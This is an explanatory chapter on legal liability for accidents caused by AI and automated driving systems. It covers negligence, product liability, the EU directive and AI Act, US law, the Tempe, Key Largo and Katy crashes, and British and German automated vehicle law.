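Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. The visitor has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the harm. This is fairly easy to show against the contractor, whose whole job was to watch the video. If the job needs professional skill, the court compares the operator with a competent member of the profession.

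The freight company may have been negligent too. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand described negligence as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose hiring more supervisors would cost $50,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1 million injury from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. They would prevent an average of $60,000 of harm a year, so the company should have hired them. Courts rarely do this calculation with real figures, and for a learned component the probabilities are often unknown.

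An employer is also liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if it chose and trained them well. The rule doesn't usually cover independent contractors, so a company's liability for a mistake by the person watching the trucks depends largely on whether that person is an employee.

### Product liability

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a badly welded bracket. Such a defect will seldom occur in a frozen network, because every copy has the same weights.

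A design defect affects every unit. In many states the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Nobody can point to a faulty line of code in a trained network, so the visitor's lawyers would probably propose changes to its training or to the system around it, such as more night images, a radar, or a monitor that stops the truck in poor light.

Failure to warn covers dangers that the developer knew or should have known about and did not disclose. A warning, such as an instruction to watch the screen at all times, may not protect a developer that could reasonably have built a safer truck.

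### Dividing the $1 million

Comparative fault divides damages in proportion to fault. Suppose a jury puts 30 per cent of the fault on the developer, 20 per cent on the freight company and 50 per cent on the contractor, who owes $500,000 but can pay only $100,000. How much the visitor receives depends on who has to cover the missing $400,000.

| Rule | Developer pays | Freight company pays | Contractor pays | Visitor receives |
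|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party pays only its own share | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Any party can be made to pay everything; the visitor collects from the developer, which recovers what it can from the others | $700,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The same, but the solvent parties split the missing money in proportion to their fault | $540,000 | $360,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
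| Each pays its own share, but the supervisor is the freight company's employee | $300,000 | $700,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

US states differ on joint and several liability, the power to collect all the compensation from any one party. Florida generally limits each party to its own share, so when a jury there gave Tesla a third of the blame for the Key Largo crash, Tesla owed a third of the compensation. Texas makes a party pay the whole only if it bears more than half the fault, and in the yard case no party does. California makes every negligent party liable for all the medical bills and lost income, but only for its own share of the pain and suffering. If medical bills and lost income made up $700,000 of the loss, the visitor could collect up to $950,000.

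If the visitor was also careless, most states reduce the award in proportion to the visitor's share of the fault, and many refuse any award once that share passes half. A few still refuse any award if the visitor was at fault at all.

### Contracts and insurance

An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone else's losses. If the freight company had agreed to indemnify the developer for every accident in the yard, under the first rule in the table it would end up paying $500,000 and the developer nothing. The developer would still have to pay the visitor first, because the visitor never signed that contract. If the freight company went bankrupt, the indemnity would be worth little.

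Indemnity terms tend to reflect bargaining power as well as fault. A large developer can refuse to sell without an indemnity, even though a freight company buying the software has no way to inspect the network whose failures it would cover.

Insurance matters more to the visitor because it adds money. If the contractor had had $400,000 of insurance, the visitor would have received the full $1 million under every rule in the table.

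### The EU Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, the visitor's best claim may soon be against the developer. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers software, whether sold in a device or run in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software.

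The new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, which a correction changed in May 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, but a product may count as new if a software update or learning in service changes it substantially. A truck sold in 2025 could therefore probably come under the new directive after a major retraining of its software.

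Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The directive does not settle whether a network with a known and accepted error rate is defective each time it makes an error. According to its preamble, foreseeable use includes the behaviour of a machine's user who loses concentration, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Developers therefore have to expect some of the lapses that experiments on supervision have measured.

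If the truck is defective, the developer owes the visitor the whole $1 million, because the fault of a third party does not reduce the developer's liability. The developer can then try to recover money from the freight company and the contractor under national law. If the contractor had been injured instead, a court could have reduced the award because of the contractor's own fault.

The freight company is not normally liable under the directive, but it becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the truck outside the developer's control and puts it back into service. Retraining the network on the company's own video might count as a substantial modification.

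No contract can limit what the injured person receives. Manufacturers can still agree among themselves who bears the cost, and a truck maker can promise a small software supplier not to recover the loss from it.

### Presumptions of defect

The visitor still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be very hard if it meant explaining what 10 million weights did that night. The directive therefore tells courts to presume a defect in certain cases:

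- The defendant fails to hand over relevant evidence that it has to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes.
- Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because the product is technically complex, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

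The last of these will probably matter most for learned components. The preamble cites machine learning as an example of complexity, and claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes their case hard to prove. Courts can presume the causal link on the same terms. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with evidence that the truck's brakes failed for an unrelated reason.

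A developer can also escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the developer itself knew. Formal verifiers may weaken this defence for small networks, because a developer would struggle to argue that an error was undiscoverable if a public tool finds a counterexample in two seconds. The defence is more plausible for networks that process camera images, because nobody can formally state the property to be verified.

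### Uneven national laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A victim generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a company, so a court in a late country would probably have to apply the old law, interpreting it in line with the new rules as far as its wording allows.

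The national laws will also differ a little. Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain, though it is unclear whether the directive permits this wording.

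Britain may also come to treat software and AI as products. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed this on 8 October 2026. Its final report is expected in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), and the government would then decide whether to legislate.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, such as the visitor's claim against the freight company. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality and let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Parliament had asked in 2020 for a stronger rule, strict liability for the operators of such systems.

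The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop its proposed AI Liability Directive. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025) reports that the Commission did so because it foresaw no agreement, at a time when the technology industry was pressing for simpler rules. The formal notice of withdrawal followed on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

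Claims against deployers and operators therefore remain under national law. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, writes that under Malta's traditional law, proving that an AI malfunctioned and who should be held liable would require complex case-by-case analysis. A victim who can choose whom to sue now has good reason to sue the developer, because the EU presumptions apply to that claim.

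### Oversight duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they cause harm, and authorities enforce it mainly with fines. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, a supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system in a safe state. The developer must also enable supervisors to remain aware of automation bias.

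Awareness is a weak requirement, given that physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong advice. The article sets no minimum share of errors that a supervisor must catch, so a developer could comply without measuring that share. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

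Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires them to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and tell the developer and the authorities. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, proof of compliance should include a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, a trigger for intervention and a record of what happens when the system misbehaves, because an organisation chart is not enough.

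These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| Kind of high-risk system | New date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification or managing road traffic | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

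Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and developers can keep selling new units of the same model. This gives developers another reason to leave a network frozen even when newer data would improve it. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, a deadline already in the original Act.

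The same regulation softened a duty on staff training. Developers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they have to take measures to help them develop that understanding.

Cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery follow their own sector rules instead. For machinery such as the yard truck, the Commission must add requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules on oversight and logging by 2 August 2028, but it does not have to include the deployer's duties. The freight company would therefore have no duty under the Act to give its supervisors fewer trucks, although it could still be negligent if it did not.

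### State law and federal bills in the United States

In the United States, claims over AI mostly fall under state tort law, which governs compensation for harm. Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have disagreed about whether it covers software. This rarely matters for software in a car or a medical device, because the whole device is a product, but it matters more for standalone software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design.

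States have also begun to pass their own laws on AI liability. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they were careful or that someone else was at fault.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified or deliberately misused a system. The RISE Act, also from 2025, would instead protect some developers from claims. Congress does not appear to have passed either bill, and both will lapse if they are still pending when its term ends on 3 January 2027.

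### Standards as evidence of care

The records that engineers keep for approval can be used as evidence in court. If a developer is accused of negligence, the two sides will argue over which standards it followed and which it ignored. In the United States, a product that violates a safety regulation is generally considered defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses. Compliance helps the defendant but does not decide the case.

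Following the custom of an industry is not a complete defence. In a 1932 case, two tugs missed weather warnings because they had no working radios, and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Learned Hand's court still held these owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Developers of learned components have fewer established standards to cite, because the main aviation standard for them is still a draft. The freight truck's developer could cite a safety case written to UL 4600, and an independent assessment of that case would probably count for more than the company's own opinion.

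### Test data as evidence of knowledge

Suppose the developer's records show that the network missed 2 per cent of people overall but 15 per cent of people in dark clothes at night. If the developer kept quiet, the records prove that it knew of the danger, which would support a claim for failure to warn. In many states, conscious disregard for safety can also lead to punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish. If the developer excluded night work from the operating domain and told the freight company why, the same records shift much of the blame to the company that ran the truck at night.

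A developer that never tested at night would have trouble using its ignorance as a defence in either the United States or the EU. American courts ask what a developer should have known as well as what it knew, and the EU directive's defence depends on what anyone could have discovered.

Claimants in the United States can obtain such records through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Many European courts have had much narrower powers, which the directive widens. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and even to compile new documents. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* lists design records, testing materials and monitoring data among the evidence a German court may demand.

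The German law goes further than the directive. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), courts can also order disclosure from third parties such as software suppliers and market regulators. To protect trade secrets, an independent expert can examine source code or training data, and at first only the other side's lawyers see the result.

### Missing logs

A log of what the camera saw, what the network reported and when the contractor intervened would resolve most of the questions in the yard case. Courts applying the EU directive presume that a product is defective if it lacks a logging function that the law requires. They presume the same if the developer has logs and refuses to disclose them.

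The presumption does not apply to every missing log. Under the AI Act, deployers must keep automatic logs for at least six months, but an injured person has three years to bring a product liability claim. A deployer could often lawfully delete the decisive log before anyone sued. Since the deployer is usually not the defendant, its missing log creates no presumption against the developer. In Germany, even a third party's refusal to obey a court order does not trigger the presumption, though the court can penalise the third party.

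American courts consider intent when a company loses electronic records. If it destroyed records it should have kept for a foreseeable lawsuit, and did so to keep them from the other side, a federal judge may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the company. Losing them through carelessness brings milder measures. A lawyer for the visitor would therefore write to the developer and the freight company within days of the accident, asking both to preserve the truck's data.

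## Crashes with a supervising driver: Tempe and Key Largo

The freight-yard accident was invented, but in two similar real crashes in the United States, a driving system failed to stop while the supervising driver was occupied with a phone. After the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, the supervisor pleaded guilty to a crime and the company faced no charges. After the 2019 crash at Key Largo, Florida, a jury assigned two thirds of the fault to the driver but still ordered the manufacturer to pay $243 million.

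### Levels of driving automation

SAE International grades driving automation from 0 to 5, according to how the system and the person share the driving.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes briefly, as automatic emergency braking does | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and stays responsible for the driving |
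| 3 | Drives in stated conditions, and may ask the person to take over | May look away, but has to take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives in stated conditions, and can stop safely without help | Nothing while the system drives |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human driver could | Nothing |

The boundary between levels 2 and 3 matters most for questions of blame. A driver who watches a film at level 2 has stopped supervising the system, but at level 3 the same driver may be using it as intended. The level describes the role the designers intend for the person, not how well the system drives.

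Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are both level 2 systems. Uber hoped its prototype car in Tempe would eventually drive itself on mapped routes, but during testing the company relied on the person in the driver's seat to prevent crashes. In practice, that person had a level 2 driver's job.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The fullest account of the Tempe crash is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB investigates accidents but does not assign legal liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

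Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's driving system was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car's radar detected her from about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
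| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around her |
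| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; no longer possible to steer around her |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounded; the software planned to slow down gradually |

The software predicted an object's movement from its type and earlier positions. But whenever it reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without those positions it could not work out her speed, so it usually assumed she was standing still. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software assumed she was moving along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. Her positions alone would have shown that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

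The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, and its training course prepared operators for jaywalkers. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them. Software could therefore have met its requirements and still missed this hazard, which makes the omission a failure of validation.

### One second without braking

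Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act. They defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt start to the braking. The software did not alert the operator when the second began. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because the design did not allow hard braking merely to soften an impact.

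In Tempe, the one-second delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph. Had the car immediately braked at the full 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the woman at about 18 mph instead of 39. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so even without the delay the car would have hit her at more than 30 mph. The seconds already lost to misclassification mattered more than the delay.

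The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber disabled it whenever the Uber system was driving. It did so because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber had in effect disabled an independent monitor that the car already had. After the crash, Uber's engineers changed their radar frequency, agreed with Volvo on which braking commands would take priority, and ran both systems together.

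### The operator and the company

The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman and did not brake until after the impact. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the place where she had put the phone, including one look of 26.5 seconds.

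The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and could have prevented the crash. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Drivers in simulator studies take 2.7 seconds on average to resume control, so the alert was too late for anyone relying on it.

Uber had many chances to find out that its operators were not watching the road. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. When they did, usually after a report, they found violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones, and dismissed nine of them. About five months before the crash, Uber also reduced the crew from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

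The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Only the operator was prosecuted. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms, so no civil jury divided the fault between the company and the operator.

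### Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

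Her family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court in Miami, arguing that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not given adequate warnings. Tesla replied that the driver alone was to blame. McGee had accepted responsibility from the start, and he had been holding down the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the car's speed. According to Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, Tesla maintained throughout that it never intended Autopilot to replace a driver's attention.

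Tesla had successfully blamed the driver before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. The Key Largo victims, however, were outside the car and had never agreed to rely on Autopilot. Judge Beth Bloom let the main defect claims in that case go to a jury.

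On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. The often-quoted figure of $42.6 million in compensatory damages is Tesla's share of a larger award:

| | Jury's award | McGee's share | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59.0 million | $39.5 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70.0 million | $46.9 million | $23.1 million |
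| Punitive damages | $200.0 million | none | $200.0 million |
| Total | $329.0 million | $86.4 million | $242.6 million |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, so the judgment does not require him to pay his share. The jury's division of fault saved Tesla $86 million, but the punitive damages cost it more than twice that. About six weeks before the trial began, Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, much less than the judgment, according to Stocktwits' *From $60M To $243M Penalty*.

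### The appeal

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to set the verdict aside, arguing that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", as The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash* reports. She refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

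Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. NetChoice, a technology trade association that joined a brief with the US Chamber of Commerce, says the award holds a 2019 car to today's industry standards. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that nothing Tesla did was reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

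The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief on 9 July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages is $387 million, which is more than the punitive award. The limit would therefore help Tesla only if the court applied it to the company's $42.6 million share. Punitive damages would then fall to about $128 million, and the total to about $170 million.

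Tesla's case seems stronger on punitive damages than on the one-third of the fault assigned to it. In February 2025, a Florida state appeals court refused to allow a punitive claim over another 2019 death involving Autopilot. The driver's widow had not shown that Tesla likely knew the feature would cause death or serious injury, according to *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* (Capriel, 2025). The Eleventh Circuit must apply the same state law, though to a different trial record.

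The plaintiffs responded in a September filing that the jury heard enough to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict and blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

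### Settlements since the verdict

Tesla has since avoided jury trials in similar cases. By February 2026 it had settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), also describes a June settlement over a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving.

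In September 2026 Tesla settled a California case about a Model S that hit a fire truck at 70 mph in 2023, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The plaintiffs relied on the name "Autopilot" and on Elon Musk's public statements. The judge had called the name "plausibly misleading" and allowed claims based on Musk's statements to proceed, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*. The terms are confidential, and no jury decided how to divide the fault.

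### A driver who overrode the system

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, went straight on where a residential street ended at a junction and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph where the limit was 30. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirms that he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but says that he overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent.

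Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July. He had told medical staff that he passed out, but hospital tests found no evidence of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, according to Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home*. Investigators also found searches such as "tesla fsd too timid" on his phone, as Engadget's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash* reports.

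The woman's family has sued the driver and Tesla. Fox 26 Houston's *Katy Tesla crash* (2026) lists claims of defective design, failure to warn and misleading marketing. The family alleges that the car either failed to recognise the end of the street or accelerated by itself. The pedal data are strong evidence against both explanations, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

An override does not automatically clear the manufacturer, since McGee was also pressing the accelerator at Key Largo. But he was holding a fairly steady speed and said he trusted the car to help him, while in the Katy crash, according to the data, the pedal was pressed to the floor. The family's best remaining argument may be that the car should not have allowed full acceleration towards a house. That argument would concern the design of the pedal override, not the quality of the self-driving software.

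### What moved the blame

A jury does not explain its percentages, so nobody can be sure which evidence led the Key Largo jury to 33 per cent. The three crashes show how the main kinds of evidence can help or hurt each side.

The warnings in the Key Largo case supported arguments on both sides. Tesla had told drivers to pay attention, and McGee had set off Autopilot's inattention warnings, which supports the view that he knew the rules. But the same warnings suggest that the car could detect an inattentive driver and still leave him in charge. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* reports that the jury faulted the system for enabling McGee to look away and failing to warn him that the road was ending.

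Marketing matters when the supervisor is a customer. Uber's operator was an employee who had completed at least three weeks of training on the system's limits and had driven the route 73 times, so she could hardly claim that advertising had misled her. McGee had only Tesla's descriptions to go on, and he testified that he thought Autopilot would assist him if he made a mistake, according to Cases of Note (2025). According to The Daily Beast, Musk said in 2018 that the bigger problem was experienced users becoming complacent. His remark weakens the claim that customers misunderstood the product, but it also shows that Tesla knew about a danger that better monitoring might have reduced.

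Both companies had notice of the need for driver monitoring. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash at Williston, Florida, the NTSB asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to develop better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged. Tesla's 2019 system relied mainly on detecting force on the steering wheel, which shows little about where the driver is looking. Uber already had the right sensor, a camera pointed at the operator, but had no one to watch the footage. Experts on driver monitoring testified before the jury in the Key Largo case, but no jury heard the evidence about oversight in the Tempe case.

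Limiting where a system works can prevent crashes only outside the permitted area. Uber's system would engage only on mapped routes, and the Tempe crash happened on one of them. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on ordinary roads, although it had designed the steering function for highways without cross traffic. Autobody News' *Tesla Ordered to Pay Part of $329M Award in Autopilot Verdict* describes this as part of what the jury held against the company. If software had blocked Autopilot at the Key Largo site, McGee would have had to steer for himself and might have watched the road. Such a block is an unusually simple alternative design for a plaintiff to propose, because it requires no change to the network.

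Logs established what had happened in all three cases. In Tempe, Uber's operator told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. In Katy, the pedal record cast doubt on the driver's account within weeks. The Key Largo data took years to emerge. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025), a critical commentary based on Electrek's reading of the trial transcripts, says that the car sent a full record of the crash to Tesla within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla later told the plaintiffs that the data did not exist. The plaintiffs' forensic expert found traces of the upload on the car's computer, and Tesla then admitted that it had the record.

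The data helped Tesla by confirming McGee's speed and inattention, but the way they came out let the plaintiffs argue concealment to a jury that was also deciding whether to punish Tesla. Tesla has denied accusations that it is slow to hand over crash data, according to Michigan Public (2025). In its post-trial motion, Tesla argued that the judge should not have admitted the evidence about the data, and gave this as one reason for a new trial.

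## Automated driving laws that relieve the person in the car

In Tempe and at Key Largo, the law treated the person behind the wheel as the driver even while software was steering. That suits level 2 systems but not level 3, where the person may look away, or level 4, where the car may be empty. Several governments have therefore written rules about who is responsible for the driving when the software does it. Britain's law relieves the person in the car of the most responsibility, but it protects nobody yet because the government has not finished the regulations it depends on.

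### Britain's safety standard

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the transport secretary to authorise a vehicle that can travel autonomously, safely and legally in stated places and circumstances. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A level 2 car does not qualify, however well it drives, because its driver must monitor it.

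The government has to judge safety by a published statement of principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall. This standard is stricter than the average of all drivers, with which Waymo compares its taxis, but it is harder to measure.

The UK government published ten draft safety principles in June 2026, listed in the National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*. They describe good driving, such as adapting to the weather and behaving predictably, but none sets a maximum crash rate. One would require any comparison with human drivers to use data that represent British conditions, so a company probably could not rely on an American crash record alone.

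Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the standard. This company would often be the manufacturer. If the car breaks a traffic rule, the government can order the company to prevent a repeat, compensate other road users or pay a penalty. Regulations may tie the penalty to the company's turnover.

### The user-in-charge

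The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the term "user-in-charge" for a person who is in the car and in a position to take control while an authorised system is driving. The Act gives this person immunity from offences that arise from the way the car is driven, such as speeding or dangerous driving. A user-in-charge who is drunk can still be guilty of being unfit to drive. The immunity also does not cover unpaid tolls, illegal parking if the person walks away from the car, or driving outside the permitted area if the person tampered with the equipment to allow it.

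The car can end the immunity by issuing a "transition demand", a request to take control within a set period. The Act does not specify how long the period is, but it must be long enough for the person to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, alert the person again when the time is up, and respond safely if the person never takes over.

Immunity therefore continues after the first alert until the period ends. It also covers later offences that result from the car's failure to deal safely with the lack of response. A person who takes over in time also has some protection. For example, if the car hands back control as it is about to cross a red light, the person commits no offence by crossing it unless their own driving from that moment falls below the standard of a careful driver.

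A defendant who claims immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the period had not ended. To rely on the exception for an unsafe response by the car, the defendant need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In practice, both sides would need the car's data.

### Who pays the victim in Britain

The immunity applies to criminal offences. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation by making the car's insurer pay when the car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* describes the 2024 Act as building on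 this arrangement.

The arrangement spares victims a long dispute between driver and manufacturer like the one that followed the Key Largo crash. It was still untested in June 2026 because the government had not listed any vehicle as automated under the 2018 Act (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026).

### What Britain still has to finish

The UK immunity did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement of safety principles. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives 9 September 2026 as the end of the consultation on the draft and the second half of 2027 for full implementation. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that on 24 September insurers were still waiting for a further consultation on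 the wider rules, and that their access to vehicle data was unsettled.

The rules on advertising are further along. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) announced regulations that reserve eight terms, including "self-driving" and "driverless", for authorised vehicles. A company convicted of breaking them could be fined, and an individual could go to prison for up to two years. The ban appears to cover Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's name for its level 2 system. "Autopilot" is not on the list, but a separate offence covers marketing that is likely to make drivers think an unauthorised car can drive itself.

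### Germany

Germany has allowed level 3 driving since 2017. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Legal framework*, the person may turn away from the traffic but must be able to retake control at any time. The statute requires them to retake control without delay when the car prompts them, or when it is obvious, even without a prompt, that the system can no longer work as intended.

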